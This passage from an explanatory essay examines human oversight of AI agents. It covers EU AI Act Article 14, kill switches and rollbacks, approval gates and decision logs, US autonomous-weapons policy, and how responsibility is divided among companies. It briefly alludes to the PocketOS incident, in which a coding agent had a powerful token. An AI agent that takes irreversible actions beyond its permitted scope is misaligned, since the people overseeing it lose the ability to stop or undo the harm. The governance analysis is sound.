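Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that Article 14 suits AI agents even where it applies. The article's requirements depend on people being able to follow a system's behaviour as it happens and to halt or reverse what it does. A rollback requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action. If a kill switch is meant to shut a system down after certain events, somebody has to specify those events in advance, which is hard if the agent works in unfamiliar situations.

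The point about rollbacks is convincing, but the one about kill switches goes too far, because a simple limit can stop a failure that nobody foresaw. If Knight Capital had connected its $2 million limit to its order router, the limit would have blocked the unwanted orders whatever had caused them. The same approach works for an agent if the harm shows up in something countable, such as money spent or records deleted, but it works badly for a single damaging email.

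Nannini and colleagues think providers can do more to make oversight work. They distinguish between reviewing actions afterwards, intervening as they happen, and monitoring continuously. If the provider's risk assessment finds an unacceptable remaining risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, reviewing an irreversible action afterwards is not enough, and the agent needs safeguards such as a confirmation step before the action, an undo function where one is possible, and limits that the deployer can tighten. If the remaining risk is acceptable, Article 14 does not require prior approval merely because an action is irreversible.

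They also propose a way to keep approval from slowing everything down. Suppose a recruitment agent wants to send 40 rejections and arrange ten interviews. A person has to approve the rejections, but the agent can keep arranging the interviews because they don't depend on that decision. It holds back only the steps that do, such as deleting the rejected applicants' files, and checks them again before resuming in case something has changed.

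Their most useful suggestion about responsibility is to record, for every consequential action, the agent's proposal, the assessed risk, who was notified, what that person decided and why. If the company also recorded how long the person had to decide, an investigator could tell a careless approval from one that nobody could have considered properly.

According to both analyses, some agents may be unable to meet the Act's requirements. Nannini and colleagues conclude this about high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways the provider can't trace. If so, a company could not solve the problem by having a person monitor the agent. The company would have to keep the agent off the market or narrow what it does.

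### Human judgement over weapons

The AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. The US Department of Defense issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Under the directive, people can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, so most of the responsibility can lie with decisions made before launch. The directive does not prescribe manual control or a minimum time for a person to intervene. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or break off or ask the operator for further input. Senior officials must review the autonomous weapons the directive covers before formal development and again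 before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for an urgent military need.

When there is very little time to intervene, this approach is more suitable than a promise that somebody will. But "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, so it is hard to prove that a commander exercised too little judgement.

US military thinking moved further toward automation in 2026. In April, the Pentagon revised a targeting doctrine without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current systems in which a human initiates actions and future ones in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". It also states that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational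 decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine a possible future.

If that future arrives, doing nothing will no longer block an attack. An officer who monitors many fast engagements would be in the crane operator's position, so most of the responsibility should fall on whoever chose the area, the permitted targets and the number of engagements per officer.

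The directive may also change. According to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the same report, a presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. That period ended in early September, and no new version seems to have appeared.

### Responsibility among peers

Teammate designs make it harder to say who is responsible, because several parties each control part of the task. Critics fear that when responsibility is divided this way, nobody feels it. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that each would leave problems to the other. A software partner could make this worse. The AI Act places its oversight duties on the organisations that provide and use AI systems, so software can take over part of the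 control without taking on any of the responsibility.

Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies are involved. In the PocketOS case, one company made the model, another made the coding agent and a third provided the hosting, while PocketOS itself had a powerful token on a developer's machine. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem. The AI Act relies on companies to pass information along the chain, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that an agent's maker will learn enough about the underlying model to give users real oversight.

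The case for calling the person and the machine peers is that it may be more accurate. If they produce control together, as Tsamados and colleagues argue, then calling the person a supervisor implies power they never had. Suppose the rescue helicopter drifts toward the mast, the winch operator calls "left" after three seconds, and the software responds too slowly. If the operator counts as the supervisor, the accident looks like a failure of supervision. Treating the two as peers divides the responsibility and also shows what needs repair: the operator answers for the call, the manufacturer for the sensor and the slow response, and the helicopter company for the procedure they agreed on.

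Dividing responsibility accurately need not leave the injured rescuer without compensation. Many legal systems let a victim claim the full amount from any one of several parties liable for the same harm, and those parties then settle their shares among themselves. But if each party expects to pay only a small share, none has a strong reason to prevent the harm. The helicopter company could address this by naming, for every task it gives the software, a person who is responsible for how the software performs the task and has the authority to stop using it for that task. If nobody who understands the task will accept that responsibility, the company has a good reason not to automate it.
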